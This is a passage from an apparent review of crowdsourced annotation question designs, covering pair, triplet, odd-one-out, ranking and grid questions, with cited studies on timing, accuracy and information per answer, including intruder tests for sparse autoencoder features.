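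The advantage of triplets over pairs has more support. In *Crowdsourced Clustering*, Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers about random pairs ("edges") and random triplets ("triangles") of items. Software then used the answers to group the items. For the same budget, triplets produced better groups.

That result depends on the price of a triplet. Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi priced questions in proportion to the number of items in them, so 1,000 triplets cost as much as 1,500 pairs. Triplets therefore give twice as many comparisons for the same money, though transitivity makes some of them redundant. With three equally common breeds, a random triplet gives about 2.3 bits and a random pair about 0.9, so triplets give more information per unit of time if they take less than two and a half times as long to answer. Lahouti and colleagues' figure of one and a half is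 well below that. *Active and Passive Query Design for Crowdsourced Clustering* (Chen, 2025) found that accuracy improved little beyond four items per question.

### How many answers real crowds needed

Chen, Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi needed 92 match answers per photograph to sort photographs of three breeds on Mechanical Turk. Workers who made no mistakes could have done it with about two.

The experiment used 473 photographs of Norfolk terriers, toy poodles and Bouviers des Flandres. Each worker answered questions about 30 pairs. The researchers did not test workers beforehand or reject any answers. The software repeated each question until the answer was sufficiently certain, or stopped after 80 tries, and used an average of 22 answers per pair. It also created extra groups for unusual-looking dogs, and each new group added comparisons for later photographs. At the end, 134 photographs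 still had no group.

The second experiment used 125 photographs of 20 bird species, with three to ten of each. The table compares these results with those of simpler methods, in which the team chooses all the pairs in advance and software looks for groups in the answers. The last column shows how far the groups were from the true ones, where zero is a perfect match.

| Photographs | Method | Answers | Answers per photograph | Distance from true groups |
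|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dog breeds | Repeat each pair until confident | 43,572 | 92 | 1.85 |
| 3 dog breeds | Best result from Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi's random questions | 17,626 | 37 | 0.23 |
| 20 bird species | Repeat each pair until confident | 15,160 | 121 | 0.88 |
| 20 bird species | Ask about every pair once | 7,750 | 62 | 1.64 |
| 20 bird species | Ask about 5,054 random pairs three times | 15,162 | 121 | 1.64 |

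Random questions worked better for the dogs and worse for the birds because of the size of the groups. Each dog had about 150 others of its breed in the collection, so even a random sample included many true matches. Each bird had only about six. When workers answered once about every pair of birds, 15.6% of the answers were wrong, or about 1,200, while answering "no" every time would have been wrong on only 4.9% of the pairs. Only 382 pairs really matched, so at least 800 of the mistakes must have been false matches, which is at least 13 per photograph and more than twice the number of true matches.

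The repeats were necessary because there were so many false matches. If workers wrongly say "yes" to 11% of non-matching pairs and the team accepts the first "yes", about six in ten photographs get the wrong species when there are 20 to choose from. Repeating each question until the team was confident of the answer reduced the share of wrongly judged pairs to 1.7%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the advice to change the photograph as well as the worker. They started with 50 dogs of each breed already grouped. In one version, every worker compared a new dog with the same member of a group. In the other, each worker compared it with a different member. Both versions used almost the same number of answers, but the first left 104 dogs without a group and the second left 38.

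Nobody timed these answers, but even at one second each, 92 answers would take about a minute and a half per photograph. Most people could probably learn to name three such different breeds in a few minutes.

Labels can be more informative than matches even when most of them are wrong. If 19 breeds are equally common, a worker who names the right one 43% of the time provides at least 0.9 bits per label. In Korlakai Vinayak and Hassibi's dog experiment, about 20% of the match results were wrong. At that error rate, a match answer provides about 0.28 bits if "yes" and "no" are equally likely and workers get both wrong equally often. The two figures come from different dogs and different workers, but the first is more than three times the second. A team that chooses match answers that are 80% accurate over labels that are 43% accurate may therefore get less information per answer.

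### Agreeing or disagreeing with a suggestion

Wang and Vasconcelos reduced the number of match questions by having a model suggest a class first. A Mechanical Turk worker sees a photograph of a bird next to three photographs of the suggested species. A second group has one photograph of each of three similar species. The worker agrees that the bird belongs with the first group, disagrees, or answers "I don't know".

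To find out which parts of this design helped, Wang and Vasconcelos removed some of them and tried names in place of photographs.

| What the worker saw with the bird | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Name of the suggested species | 60.1% |
| The name, and names of similar species | 66.2% |
| Photographs of the suggested species | 61.1% |
| The photographs, and photographs of similar species | 68.7% |
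| Both groups of photographs, with the telling parts of the bird highlighted | 74.3% |

The plainest match question, in the third row, did barely better than giving workers a name they might never have heard. Bird names often describe the bird, as with the red-headed woodpecker, which may have helped the workers who saw only names. The larger gain came from showing the similar species. A worker who sees only red-headed woodpeckers may accept any woodpecker with some red on its head. Also showing a red-bellied woodpecker, whose head is only partly red, makes the difference easier to notice.

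These percentages also depend on how good the suggestions are. When Wang and Vasconcelos used better models, the workers' accuracy rose from roughly 66% to a little over 70%. But the best of those models was right 70% of the time, so a worker who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. A team using this method should compare its workers' accuracy with the model's before paying for their answers.

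For a direct comparison with labelling, Wang and Vasconcelos used an earlier method that first teaches workers the classes and then asks them to name each one. They ran two tests, each with five species.

| Species | Correct after teaching and naming | Correct when agreeing or disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| Gulls | 68.3% | 74.1% |

Naming did better on the butterflies, which are easier to tell apart, and matching did better on the gulls. But the two columns don't measure quite the same skill. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five names and about half the time with agree or disagree. A correct "disagree" also leaves the photograph without a name. The models trained on the answers give a fairer comparison, and there too naming was ahead on butterflies, by 4.5 percentage points, and matching was ahead on gulls, by 3.1. Five classes are also few enough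 to memorise. Teaching annotators 100 or 200 species would be much harder, while the agree-or-disagree question would stay the same.

The strongest argument for this design is its low price. Wang and Vasconcelos paid workers one cent per answer and assumed that an expert label costs a dollar. In a simulation based on real workers' error rates, they spent $800 on a mix of crowd answers and expert labels and got a bird classifier as accurate as one trained on $1,700 of expert labels. The savings would shrink if workers were paid more or expert labels cost less.

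They also found that it matters which photographs the crowd sees. Active learning usually selects the photographs the model is least sure of, since their labels should teach it the most. With these workers, that worked worse than choosing at random, because the photographs that confused the model confused them too. Choosing the ones the model was most confident about worked best.

### Recognising individual animals

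Ecologists who study leopards or hyenas often need to know which individual animal is in a photograph to count a population or follow its movements. A new survey has no list of individuals to choose from, so annotators can't answer class-label questions until someone has matched the photographs.

*Spotted* (Kelebek, Hindel and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of photographs from automatic cameras in Zimbabwe: 717 photographs of 102 leopards, 704 of 109 spotted hyenas, and 1,871 of 415 spotted hyenas. An expert judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same animal, at a rate of 5.78 pairs a minute. That is about 10 seconds per answer, several times slower than the match answers assumed in theoretical examples. Many of the photographs were dark or blurred, or showed the animal from an awkward angle.

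The leopard photographs formed 256,686 possible pairs, so the expert needed good candidate matches. Kelebek and colleagues' software multiplies a vision model's score for how alike the animals look by a score for whether one animal could have been at both cameras. The second score is close to zero if two distant cameras took their pictures a few minutes apart. Leopards tend to stay in one area, so location is informative even without the pictures. Using only location and time, the software put a true match among its top 20 suggestions for 97% of the leopard photographs. For the two sets of photographs of hyenas, which travel further, the figures were 81% and 56%.

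The software also uses transitivity to skip questions, and it starts with uncertain pairs. The opposite worked for Wang and Vasconcelos, but here an expert answers the questions, and hard pairs are less of a risk when the annotator can judge them.

Kelebek and colleagues then simulated the whole job, using the known identities as the expert's answers and the measured speed to calculate the time. Finding all the leopard matches took 31.8 hours with an existing vision model that proposed its best-scoring pair each time, and 9.8 hours with the new software. The number of answers per photograph fell from about 15 to fewer than five, and the time per photograph fell from 160 seconds to 49.

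These timings suggest a case in which matching is probably faster than labelling. Suppose the ecologists already had a catalogue with one photograph of each of the 102 leopards, and the expert identified the leopard in a new photograph by looking through it. At ten seconds per pair, the expert spends about five seconds on each photograph. If the search ends halfway through the catalogue on average, it takes more than four minutes, over five times as long as matching with the new software. Nobody has timed such a search, and an expert who knows the animals well could be much faster.

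Match questions were faster because the software suggested candidates. Without suggestions, the expert would need about nine minutes to compare a photograph with the 102 leopards one pair at a time, twice as long as looking through the catalogue. The same software could also put the likeliest leopards at the front of the catalogue, which would remove much of the advantage of match questions.

The real job would take longer than the simulated one. The simulated expert never made a mistake, and the timing ended once the last true match was found. A real expert can't know that none are left, and would have to keep checking or accept that some are missing. In 86 hours on the largest set of hyenas, the simulated expert found 95.6% of the matches with the new software and 52.4% with the older approach. Missed matches can make one hyena look like two, so an ecologist who stops early may overestimate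 the population.

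## Spot-the-outlier questions: how they work and when they fail

Software that suggests likely matches, like the leopard software, can also gather a whole batch of photographs that probably belong together. An annotator can then check the batch by looking for one that doesn't. For the dog team, the procedure would go like this:

1. A model gathers a batch of photographs that seem to show the same breed.
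2. A worker looks at the batch and picks the dog of a different breed.
3. The software records that the remaining dogs match one another and that the picked dog matches none of them.
4. The picked photograph returns to the pile, and the model tries it in a batch of another breed.

The fourth step can take several attempts, because the worker's answer rules out only one breed for the picked dog. The remaining dogs form a group, but nothing yet links them to other batches of the same breed. The team can make that link by including a dog from a finished group in a later batch.

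If exactly one of B photographs is an outlier and the others all match, one answer shows whether each of the B(B − 1)/2 pairs matches. Eight photographs form 28 pairs, of which 21 match and seven don't.

Counting the 28 pairs that one outlier answer settles in a batch of eight photographs makes outlier questions look more efficient than they are. A worker who compares one photograph with each of the others gives seven match answers, and by transitivity these also settle all 28 pairs, unless that photograph is the outlier. If the team already knows that there is exactly one outlier, a worker can find it with just over three match answers on average. The outlier answer itself gives only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, since it picks one of eight possibilities. Everything else the team learns about the 28 pairs comes from its assumption that the batch has exactly one outlier.

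### How often a batch has exactly one outlier

Random batches almost never contain photographs of one class plus a single outlier. For the dog team, the chance is about 3% with three photographs and less than one in 100 billion with eight, so something has to sort the photographs first.

Even fairly accurate sorting often produces the wrong kind of batch. Suppose each photograph belongs in its batch with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one outlier is then

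B(1 − q)q^(B − 1).

For q = 0.9, this is highest for batches of nine or ten, at about 39%. The table's figures for batches of ten are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Photographs sorted correctly | No outlier | Exactly one outlier | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| 80% | 11% | 27% | 62% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 95% | 60% | 32% | 9% |
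| 99% | 90% | 9% | 0.4% |

Under this model, at most 39% of batches of ten contain exactly one outlier, however accurate the sorting is. Beyond the accuracy that gives this maximum, more batches have no outlier, and below it, more have several.

A worker who must always pick one dog will therefore usually cause the software to record errors. If all ten dogs are Norfolk terriers, the worker still picks one, and the software records nine false non-matches. If two of the ten are Norwich terriers and the worker picks one of them, the software wrongly matches the other with the eight Norfolks and wrongly records the two Norwich terriers as a non-match. In both cases, nine of the 45 pairs are wrong.

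Real sorting errors also tend to come in clumps, which the formula doesn't account for. A model that confuses the two terriers might produce a batch with five of each, in which no dog is the odd one out. The team can avoid this problem by showing one confirmed Norfolk as a reference, so workers know which breed belongs in the batch.

### Adding a "none" option

Another remedy is to let workers answer "none" and to repeat the question until they do. If the model sorts 90% of the photographs correctly, a batch of ten contains one outlier on average and so needs two answers, one to remove the outlier and a final "none". With 100 such batches, one per breed, workers would give 200 answers and remove 100 photographs. An expert could then name the 100 groups and the 100 removed photographs, which takes 200 labels instead of 1,000.

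Outlier questions may not be faster than matching. In a batch of ten photographs, comparing one with the other nine takes nine match questions of two photographs each, so the worker looks at 18. Repeating the outlier question until the answer is "none" shows the worker about 18.5 on average. In Lahouti and colleagues' trial, the time per answer depended mostly on the number of photographs, and on that basis the two methods would take about equally long. If workers can mark every outlier at once, as in the select-all grids on many websites, they look at only ten photographs per batch, which would save almost half the time.

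The outliers left for people to find are likely to take longer to spot. Workers may not have to study every photograph to notice an obvious outlier, such as a Great Dane among terriers, but a model would probably have kept that photograph out of the batch.

With only three photographs, "none" could mean that all three match or that all three differ, so workers need a separate button for each case, as in Lahouti and colleagues' triplet question. Vinayak, Zrnic and Hassibi simulated answers of this kind in *Tensor-Based Crowdsourced Clustering via Triangle Queries*. Three separate match answers can contradict one another, but one of their models suggests that someone who sees all three photographs at once can notice the contradiction and think again.

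Suppose a worker gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time but rethinks all three comparisons whenever they conflict. In Vinayak and colleagues' model, the error rate per pair falls to about 5% if there is one outlier and to 2.5% if all three items match. In practice, workers may be less careful. Asking for the full grouping also becomes impractical in larger batches, since eight photographs can be grouped in 4,140 ways, while an outlier question with a "none" option has only nine possible answers.

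The equivalent option for class-label questions seems to add little work. Liao and colleagues added "None of These" to a list of similar classes and mixed in photographs that belonged to none of them. Even when half the photographs were irrelevant, labelling stayed about as efficient.

A team might gain more by improving the sorting than by refining the question. On the smaller set of hyenas, Kelebek and colleagues' new software put a true match among its top five suggestions only two percentage points more often than the older model did, but it needed 42% fewer match answers to finish. That cut the estimated time from 37.4 hours to 21.7. Some of that gain may come from how the new software chooses its questions.

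### The missing timed trial

No published trial seems to compare how long outlier questions and class labels take for the same items. The closest evidence compares questions about several items with questions about pairs.

*CrowdER* (2012) describes a system for finding duplicate records in a database. Some crowd workers judged records in pairs, while others saw several records together and grouped the duplicates. In one comparison, a grouping task took about 15% less time than a pair task. Grouping also delivered the full set of results sooner on a collection with many added duplicates, but not clearly on the original collection. Outlier questions should also help more when there are many duplicates, because they save the most comparisons when most of the items in a batch match.

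One reviewer of *Crowdsourced Clustering* objected that the submission gave no source for its assumption that a triplet costs 1.5 times as much as a pair, and asked whether triplets would still outperform pairs if they cost more. A later trial by Lahouti and colleagues supports that ratio, but neither paper timed the simpler task of picking one outlier.

### Cleaning a labelled collection

Outlier questions suit collections that already have labels, because the items can be grouped by label. Workers checked Places, a collection of scene photographs, in roughly this way, by picking out pictures that didn't fit a category. But if 99% of the labels are right, the correct answer for about nine in ten batches of ten pictures is "none".

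The labelling tool *cVIL* (2024) makes that confirmation the main step. In one example, a user sorts 4,000 images of people by hair colour. The user selects a range of images that a model has classified as showing black hair with fairly high confidence, and the tool displays the images in that range with the lowest confidence. If they all show black hair, the user labels them together; otherwise, the user changes the selection. The user can still label difficult images one at a time.

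In a user study, people preferred this tool to an older one in which they picked single images from a scatterplot, and they labelled more accurately with it. The two tools differ in more than batching, so the study doesn't show how much the batches contributed. Annotators are also unlikely to catch mistakes that the model is confident about, because the newer tool is least likely to show them those images.

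Software can also look for outliers. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019), a model trained without labels compares each overhead image with its nearest neighbours in the same class. It flags an image if its distance from them is more than two standard deviations away from the class average. Some of the flagged images were mislabelled, but others were correctly labelled and showed objects that were partly hidden, crowded together or on unusual backgrounds.

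Somebody therefore has to check the flagged images before deleting any. If the distances followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 2% of the images in a class even if every label were correct. In a class of 1,000 images with ten wrong labels, it might flag all ten and more than 20 correctly labeled images. Deleting the correctly labeled images would make the collection look cleaner, but would leave fewer examples of hidden objects and odd backgrounds for training a model.

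People can make the same mistake. The workers who separated poodles by haircut noticed a real difference, but it had nothing to do with breed.

### The odd one out by similarity

When people choose the odd one out by general resemblance instead of by class, their answer depends on what they pay attention to. The researchers who asked about the abacus, the beetle and the bison have since collected many more of these judgments. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), by Hebart, Contier and colleagues, reports 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people about 1,854 kinds of object.

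Workers answered 20 questions per task. Hebart and colleagues told them to focus on the objects but didn't explain what would make one odd. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the collection covers less than half a percent of them. The researchers chose triplets so that each pair of objects appeared together about eight times, usually with a different third object.

To measure agreement, researchers showed some triplets to many people. On average, about 68% chose the most popular answer, where guessing would give a little over a third. Other workers saw the same triplet twice within one task and repeated their own choice 86% of the time. The 86% probably overstates their consistency, because only 16 to 20 questions separated the two showings and some workers may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement comes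 from real differences between people rather than careless clicking.

A majority vote means something different for an outlier question than for a class label. When 68% of workers label a dog a poodle and the rest disagree, one group is wrong. But if 68% pick the abacus as the odd one out, the others may have noticed a different resemblance, and asking another hundred people won't settle who is right.

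A single pick also doesn't show why the person made it. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, give the example of a dog, a cow and a car. The dog is more like the cow, but that could be because both are alive, both are natural, or they have a similar size or shape. Their software looks for a small set of properties that would explain many similarities. Hebart and colleagues did something similar with the THINGS answers and found 66 properties, up from 49 in the earlier, smaller collection. The extra answers helped separate "plant-related" from "green", for instance, but didn't improve predictions of which object people would pick.

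### Asking people what the difference is

Researchers can also ask people directly why an item is the outlier. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai adapted the question "which one does not belong?" to collect descriptions. A worker sees three items and names a feature that two of them share and the third lacks.

Comparing items helps because people who see one at a time tend to describe whatever is most obvious. Zou and colleagues first asked ten workers to tag ten video clips from a dictionary of American Sign Language, all showing the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The workers produced 33 tags, such as "beard" and "hand movement", and every tag fit all ten clips equally well. A worker who sees three clips side by side might instead say that two of the signs use only one hand.

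Annotators are asked what two items share because asking how one item differs from the other two can bring out details found in only one picture. Zou and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people judge similarity by the features things share and pay less attention to features both lack, such as a green scarf that neither of two people is wearing.

Random triplets soon draw repetitive answers. For random clips of signs, 60% of the answers were about whether a sign used one hand or two. If half the faces in a collection are male and half female, three-quarters of random triplets contain two of one sex and one of the other, and most workers will mention that. Zou and colleagues avoid this by having workers mark every item that has a newly named feature. The software then skips any triplet that the marked features already split two against one. Once the male faces are marked,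 it shows three men or three women, so workers have to name a different feature.

They tested this on 100 sign clips, 100 faces and 100 pictures of ties, tiles and flags. The table shows how many useful features each method had found after 35 questions, averaged over two runs. A feature counted only if it differed from every other feature on at least 10% of the items and was neither almost universal nor almost absent.

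| Method | Signs | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets chosen with the help of earlier answers | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random triplets | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Pairs chosen with the help of earlier answers | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Tags for single items | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Pairs did badly because a few good features were enough to distinguish every two items, which left the software with no pairs to ask about. A triplet can still be useful then, because annotators can say what two of the items have in common.

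In theory, the advantage of using earlier answers to choose triplets, rather than choosing them at random, grows quickly. Suppose the items have 20 independent features, each present in half of them, and everyone notices the features in the same order. Finding all 20 takes at most 53 questions on average when earlier answers guide the choice, and more than 7,500 with random triplets. Real crowds are more varied, which helps because people mention different features.

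These totals leave out the work of marking which items have each feature. Zou and colleagues consider that work modest because workers who marked many images at once needed less than a second per image. That is faster than most estimates for a match answer, but the workers' question, "is this a man?", is easier than most questions that teams need to ask.

Workers also differ in how specific their answers are. Shown a goat, a kangaroo and a car, one worker may say that two are animals and another that two are mammals. General answers make fine distinctions harder to find. In a collection of living things, a worker shown two birds and a tree could say "animal", so the software may have to show two birds and a fish to get the answer "bird". If no feature fits exactly two of the three items, the right answer is "none". After a long run of such answers, the team can stop looking in that part of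 the collection.

Before workers start picking outliers, the dog team could ask them a few dozen questions like these to learn, at little cost, what they look at. If nobody mentions ears, the team should add them to the instructions.

### Testing whether a model's features make sense

Researchers who study neural networks use outlier questions differently, to test whether the other items make sense as a group. They already know which item is the outlier, so if people can't find it, the others may not belong together. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took the idea from a 2009 study in which people looked for the out-of-place word among words that software had assigned to one topic.

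Paulo and Belrose tested sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a neural network into many features, each active on only some inputs. One feature might respond to dates and another to legal language. Researchers usually check a feature by having a language model describe it and then testing the description, so a bad score can mean a bad description or a bad feature. The intruder test needs no description. A person sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and picks the one that doesn't fit. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

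Across 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four texts were the ones that activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The researchers answered the questions themselves, so outsiders might do worse. They answered only about 10 to 20 questions per feature, so each feature's score is rough. With ten questions, a feature with no pattern would score 40% or more by chance about one time in eight.

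Paulo and Belrose also gave the test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.85, though it found fewer intruders. A method that used a much smaller model to measure how similar the texts were had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) rate the clarity of features without human judges. This is fast enough for large models, but the ratings are only useful if they agree with how people would judge the features.

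How well an outlier question works depends on the rest of the batch. In one variation, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so much more strongly or weakly than the other four. The language model Llama 3.1 picked out a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong example among four weak ones, it did no better than chance and sometimes worse, at around 13%. This is probably because the strong examples had something obvious in common and the weak ones didn't, so there was no group for the strong example to stand out from.

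A simpler approach is to show people a group with no intruder and ask if they see a pattern. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues extracted 8,100 features from 162 image models and had crowd workers judge 1,059 of them. The workers saw the 64 images that scored highest on a feature and said whether the images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the features found in only one or a few models, compared with 4% of those that recurred across many models. But this question has no known right answer, and people may see patterns that aren't there. An intruder test would expose this error, because an imagined pattern doesn't help people find the intruder.

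In their intruder test, Paulo and Belrose highlighted the words that activated the feature in the real examples and random words in the intruder. Someone could in principle spot the intruder by its haphazard highlighting without understanding the feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein shapes, addresses this by copying the highlighting from a real example onto the intruder.

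That study also shows that it is hard to guarantee exactly one outlier, even when researchers build every batch themselves. They took each intruder from a protein that supplied none of the feature's examples, but the feature was also active in the intruder in 329 of 5,640 trials (5.8%). These faulty trials were concentrated among the features that are active most often. One such feature had a faulty intruder in 22 of its 24 trials and failed the test, although the judge found the intruder in one of the two valid trials.

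## How many items to show at once

A worker who picks one photograph out of S gives at most log₂ S bits. Going from four photographs to eight raises that maximum by one bit, and so does going from eight to sixteen, which adds twice as many photographs. At some batch size, another photograph takes more time to look at than its extra information justifies.

To find that size, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculate the information rate by dividing an answer's expected bits by its expected seconds.

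The best number of photographs to show depends heavily on how much of the time is fixed. Workers have to load the screen, read the instruction and click, however many photographs they see. Suppose this takes a seconds, each photograph adds b seconds, and every photograph is equally likely to be the right pick. Showing S photographs then yields log₂ S ÷ (a + bS) bits per second, which is highest when S(ln S − 1) = a/b. With no fixed time, the best S is about 2.7, so three is the best whole number. The table assumes one second per photograph.

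| Photographs | Bits | Bits per second, no fixed time | Bits per second, four fixed seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

If each question takes a fixed four seconds in addition to the time that depends on the number of photographs, the best number to show rises from three to six, though anything from four to eight does almost as well. In Lahouti and colleagues' trial with dog photographs, the time per question was roughly proportional to the number shown, which favours small batches.

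Mistakes are another reason to keep batches small, because a larger batch is more likely to contain look-alikes. A pick from eight photographs gives 3 bits of information if the worker is always right. This falls to about 2.3 bits if the worker is right 90% of the time and 1.3 bits at 70%, assuming the wrong picks are spread evenly over the other seven. For outlier questions, a large batch also often contains no outlier or several.

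### Picking one word or ranking the list

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and timed them on lists of two to eight words. Participants either picked the most positive word and labelled it, or ranked all the words and placed a bar between the negative and the positive ones. For a list of S words, straight lines fitted to the times give:

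- **Picking and labelling one word:** 4.01 + 0.63S seconds
- **Ranking all the words:** −0.32 + 4.41S seconds

An extra word therefore adds about 0.6 seconds to a pick and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. The next table combines these times with the most information each answer could give, which is 1 + log₂ S bits for a pick with its label and log₂ (S + 1)! bits for a ranking. A ranking has (S + 1)! possible answers because S words can be ordered in S! ways and the bar can go in S + 1 places.

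| Words | Seconds to pick | Most bits per second | Seconds to rank | Most bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.38 | 8.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.46 | 17.3 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 0.46 | 26.1 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 0.44 | 35.0 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 0.42 | 43.8 | 0.58 |

On these upper limits, picking is most efficient with five words. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also allowed for inconsistent answers, the best size was three. A longer list is more likely to contain two words that are almost equally positive, and the choice between them is partly chance. Picking from ten words taught their model more per answer than picking from three, but less per minute.

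Ranking kept improving up to ten words, the longest list considered. The number of possible orders grows so fast that the bits increase slightly faster than the number of words, while the time grows linearly. But nobody ranked more than eight words, so the result for ten assumes that the linear trend continues. If time instead grows with the square of the list length, the fit is only slightly worse, explaining 36% of the variation instead of 37%, and the upper limit peaks at seven or eight words.

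A high information rate also doesn't guarantee the fastest learning. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that ranking has a higher information rate than picking at every list length, but in their learning test, with four words at a time, ranking took 55 minutes and picking took 51.

The 95 minutes for plain labels is less certain. The participants only picked and ranked, so the 4.37 seconds for labelling a single word is an estimate. If people can label a word in less than 2.3 seconds, labels would be the fastest of the three. That seems possible, because labelling only requires reading one word and choosing between two answers.

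In the learning test, the software simulated each annotator by drawing a word's score from a distribution with the same average and spread as real people's scores. These simulated scores are as reliable for the tenth word on a list as for the first. Real people seem to find ranking harder to get right than picking. Of 101 participants, 83 passed the attention checks for picking but only 63 passed those for ranking, although each check had only two words. The researchers excluded everyone who failed, so the times come from the more careful participants.

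The best list size of three doesn't apply to outlier questions either. Every list has a most positive word, and a reader can find it by remembering the most positive one so far, but someone looking for an outlier first has to work out what the other items have in common.

### Choosing similar images from a grid

*Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (Wilber, Kwak and Belongie, 2014) tested larger batches on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a photograph of a dish next to a grid of other dishes, and clicked a fixed number of dishes they thought would taste most like it. Every clicked dish counts as more similar to the first one than every unclicked dish, so clicking k of n dishes gives k(n − k) comparisons. Clicking four out of sixteen gives 48.

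Those 48 comparisons carry much less information than 48 separate answers. There are 1,820 ways to choose four images out of sixteen, so the answer can't give more than 10.8 bits. In simulations, Wilber and colleagues found that a comparison from a grid taught their software less than a random single comparison. A screen with a grid still taught it more than a screen with a single comparison, because each grid provided so many comparisons.

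The software used the answers to build a map in which similar dishes lie close together. The researchers measured the map's error by counting the comparisons on which it disagreed with a map built from all the answers. Guessing would get half of the comparisons wrong. The two columns of bits are calculated from the number of possible answers.

| Images clicked | Seconds per answer | Most bits per answer | Most bits per second | Map error after 100 answers | Workers' hourly pay |
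|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 46.8% | $10.09 |
| 1 of 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 40.0% | $11.85 |
| 1 of 12 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.86 | 40.6% | $8.64 |
| 1 of 16 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 41.3% | $5.36 |
| 4 of 8 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 0.80 | 27.3% | $4.71 |
| 4 of 12 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 1.03 | 23.5% | $4.15 |
| 4 of 16 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 1.13 | 23.1% | $3.76 |

When workers clicked one image, a grid of eight was best, and larger grids took longer without improving the map. When they clicked four images, the map was still improving slightly at a grid size of sixteen. Oddly, grids of eight took less time than grids of four, possibly because one very fast worker answered 800 of the one-of-eight questions in an average of 2.1 seconds each.

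Wilber and colleagues recommend large grids because they produced the best map for the money. But they paid one cent per answer regardless of grid size, and much of the saving therefore came from workers doing more for the same pay. Measured in time, grids of twelve and sixteen images are almost equal. With four clicks per grid, 100 answers took 14.5 minutes with twelve images and 16 minutes with sixteen, and the errors differed by less than half a percentage point.

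The price also affects the comparison with single questions. Wilber and colleagues estimate that $0.75 spent on the largest grids gives a map as good as $5.00 spent on single comparisons. They drew the single comparisons from the reference map rather than collecting and timing them. If a single comparison takes three seconds and the team pays by the hour, the saving falls from more than sixfold to about twofold. They advise using the largest grid that still earns workers $6 an hour, but at one cent an answer, none of the grids with four clicks paid that much.

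More comparisons per answer don't always make a better map. When simulated workers picked from grids of twelve images, picking three gave a better map than picking six, although six picks produce 36 comparisons and three produce 27. Wilber and colleagues suggest that a smaller selection locates an image more precisely among its nearest neighbours.

### Putting images in order

People can rank images much faster than the word-ranking times suggest. In *Beyond Comparing Image Pairs*, Liang and Grauman (2014) had people order images by a quality such as how open a landscape looks. Ordering four images took 3.72 seconds on average, while comparing two separate pairs took 3.57. Ordering four images determines the order within all six possible pairs, which would take about three times as long to compare separately. Without ties, the ordering gives up to 4.6 bits and the two comparisons give up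 to 2, so the annotator can give more than twice as much information in about the same time.

The layout made ranking easy by turning it into a short series of picks. The annotator clicked the image with the most openness, or several images if they looked equal, and these disappeared. The annotator then repeated this with the remaining images until none were left.

Liang and Grauman also tested which images to show together. Sets whose order the software is least sure of should be the most useful, but they often contain images that people can't rank reliably either. The best method chose images that the software ranked close together but that looked different overall. In a live test on Mechanical Turk, it needed 39% fewer annotations than random choice to reach the same accuracy. Both methods used sets of four, so the reduction came from the choice of images, not the batch size.

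In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) timed workers as they ranked larger sets of food pictures by similarity to a reference picture. The time rose only modestly up to seven pictures, including the reference, and then much more steeply.

The extra work became noticeable at seven items, but Canal and colleagues didn't test whether seven is the best size for training a model. For their training data, they collected 192,000 answers from more than 7,000 people, using sets of three and five. When their software chose the pictures, sets of five gave more accurate predictions than sets of three for the same total working time. In simulations with randomly chosen sets, size made no difference once they allowed for the number of comparisons in each answer. Larger sets therefore seem to help most when software chooses the items.

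Workers also gave more coherent answers with five pictures than with three, in that their rankings better fitted the similarity map learned from all the answers. Canal and colleagues suspect that the extra pictures helped people see which kind of similarity mattered. That could offset some of the errors from a larger batch, up to a point.

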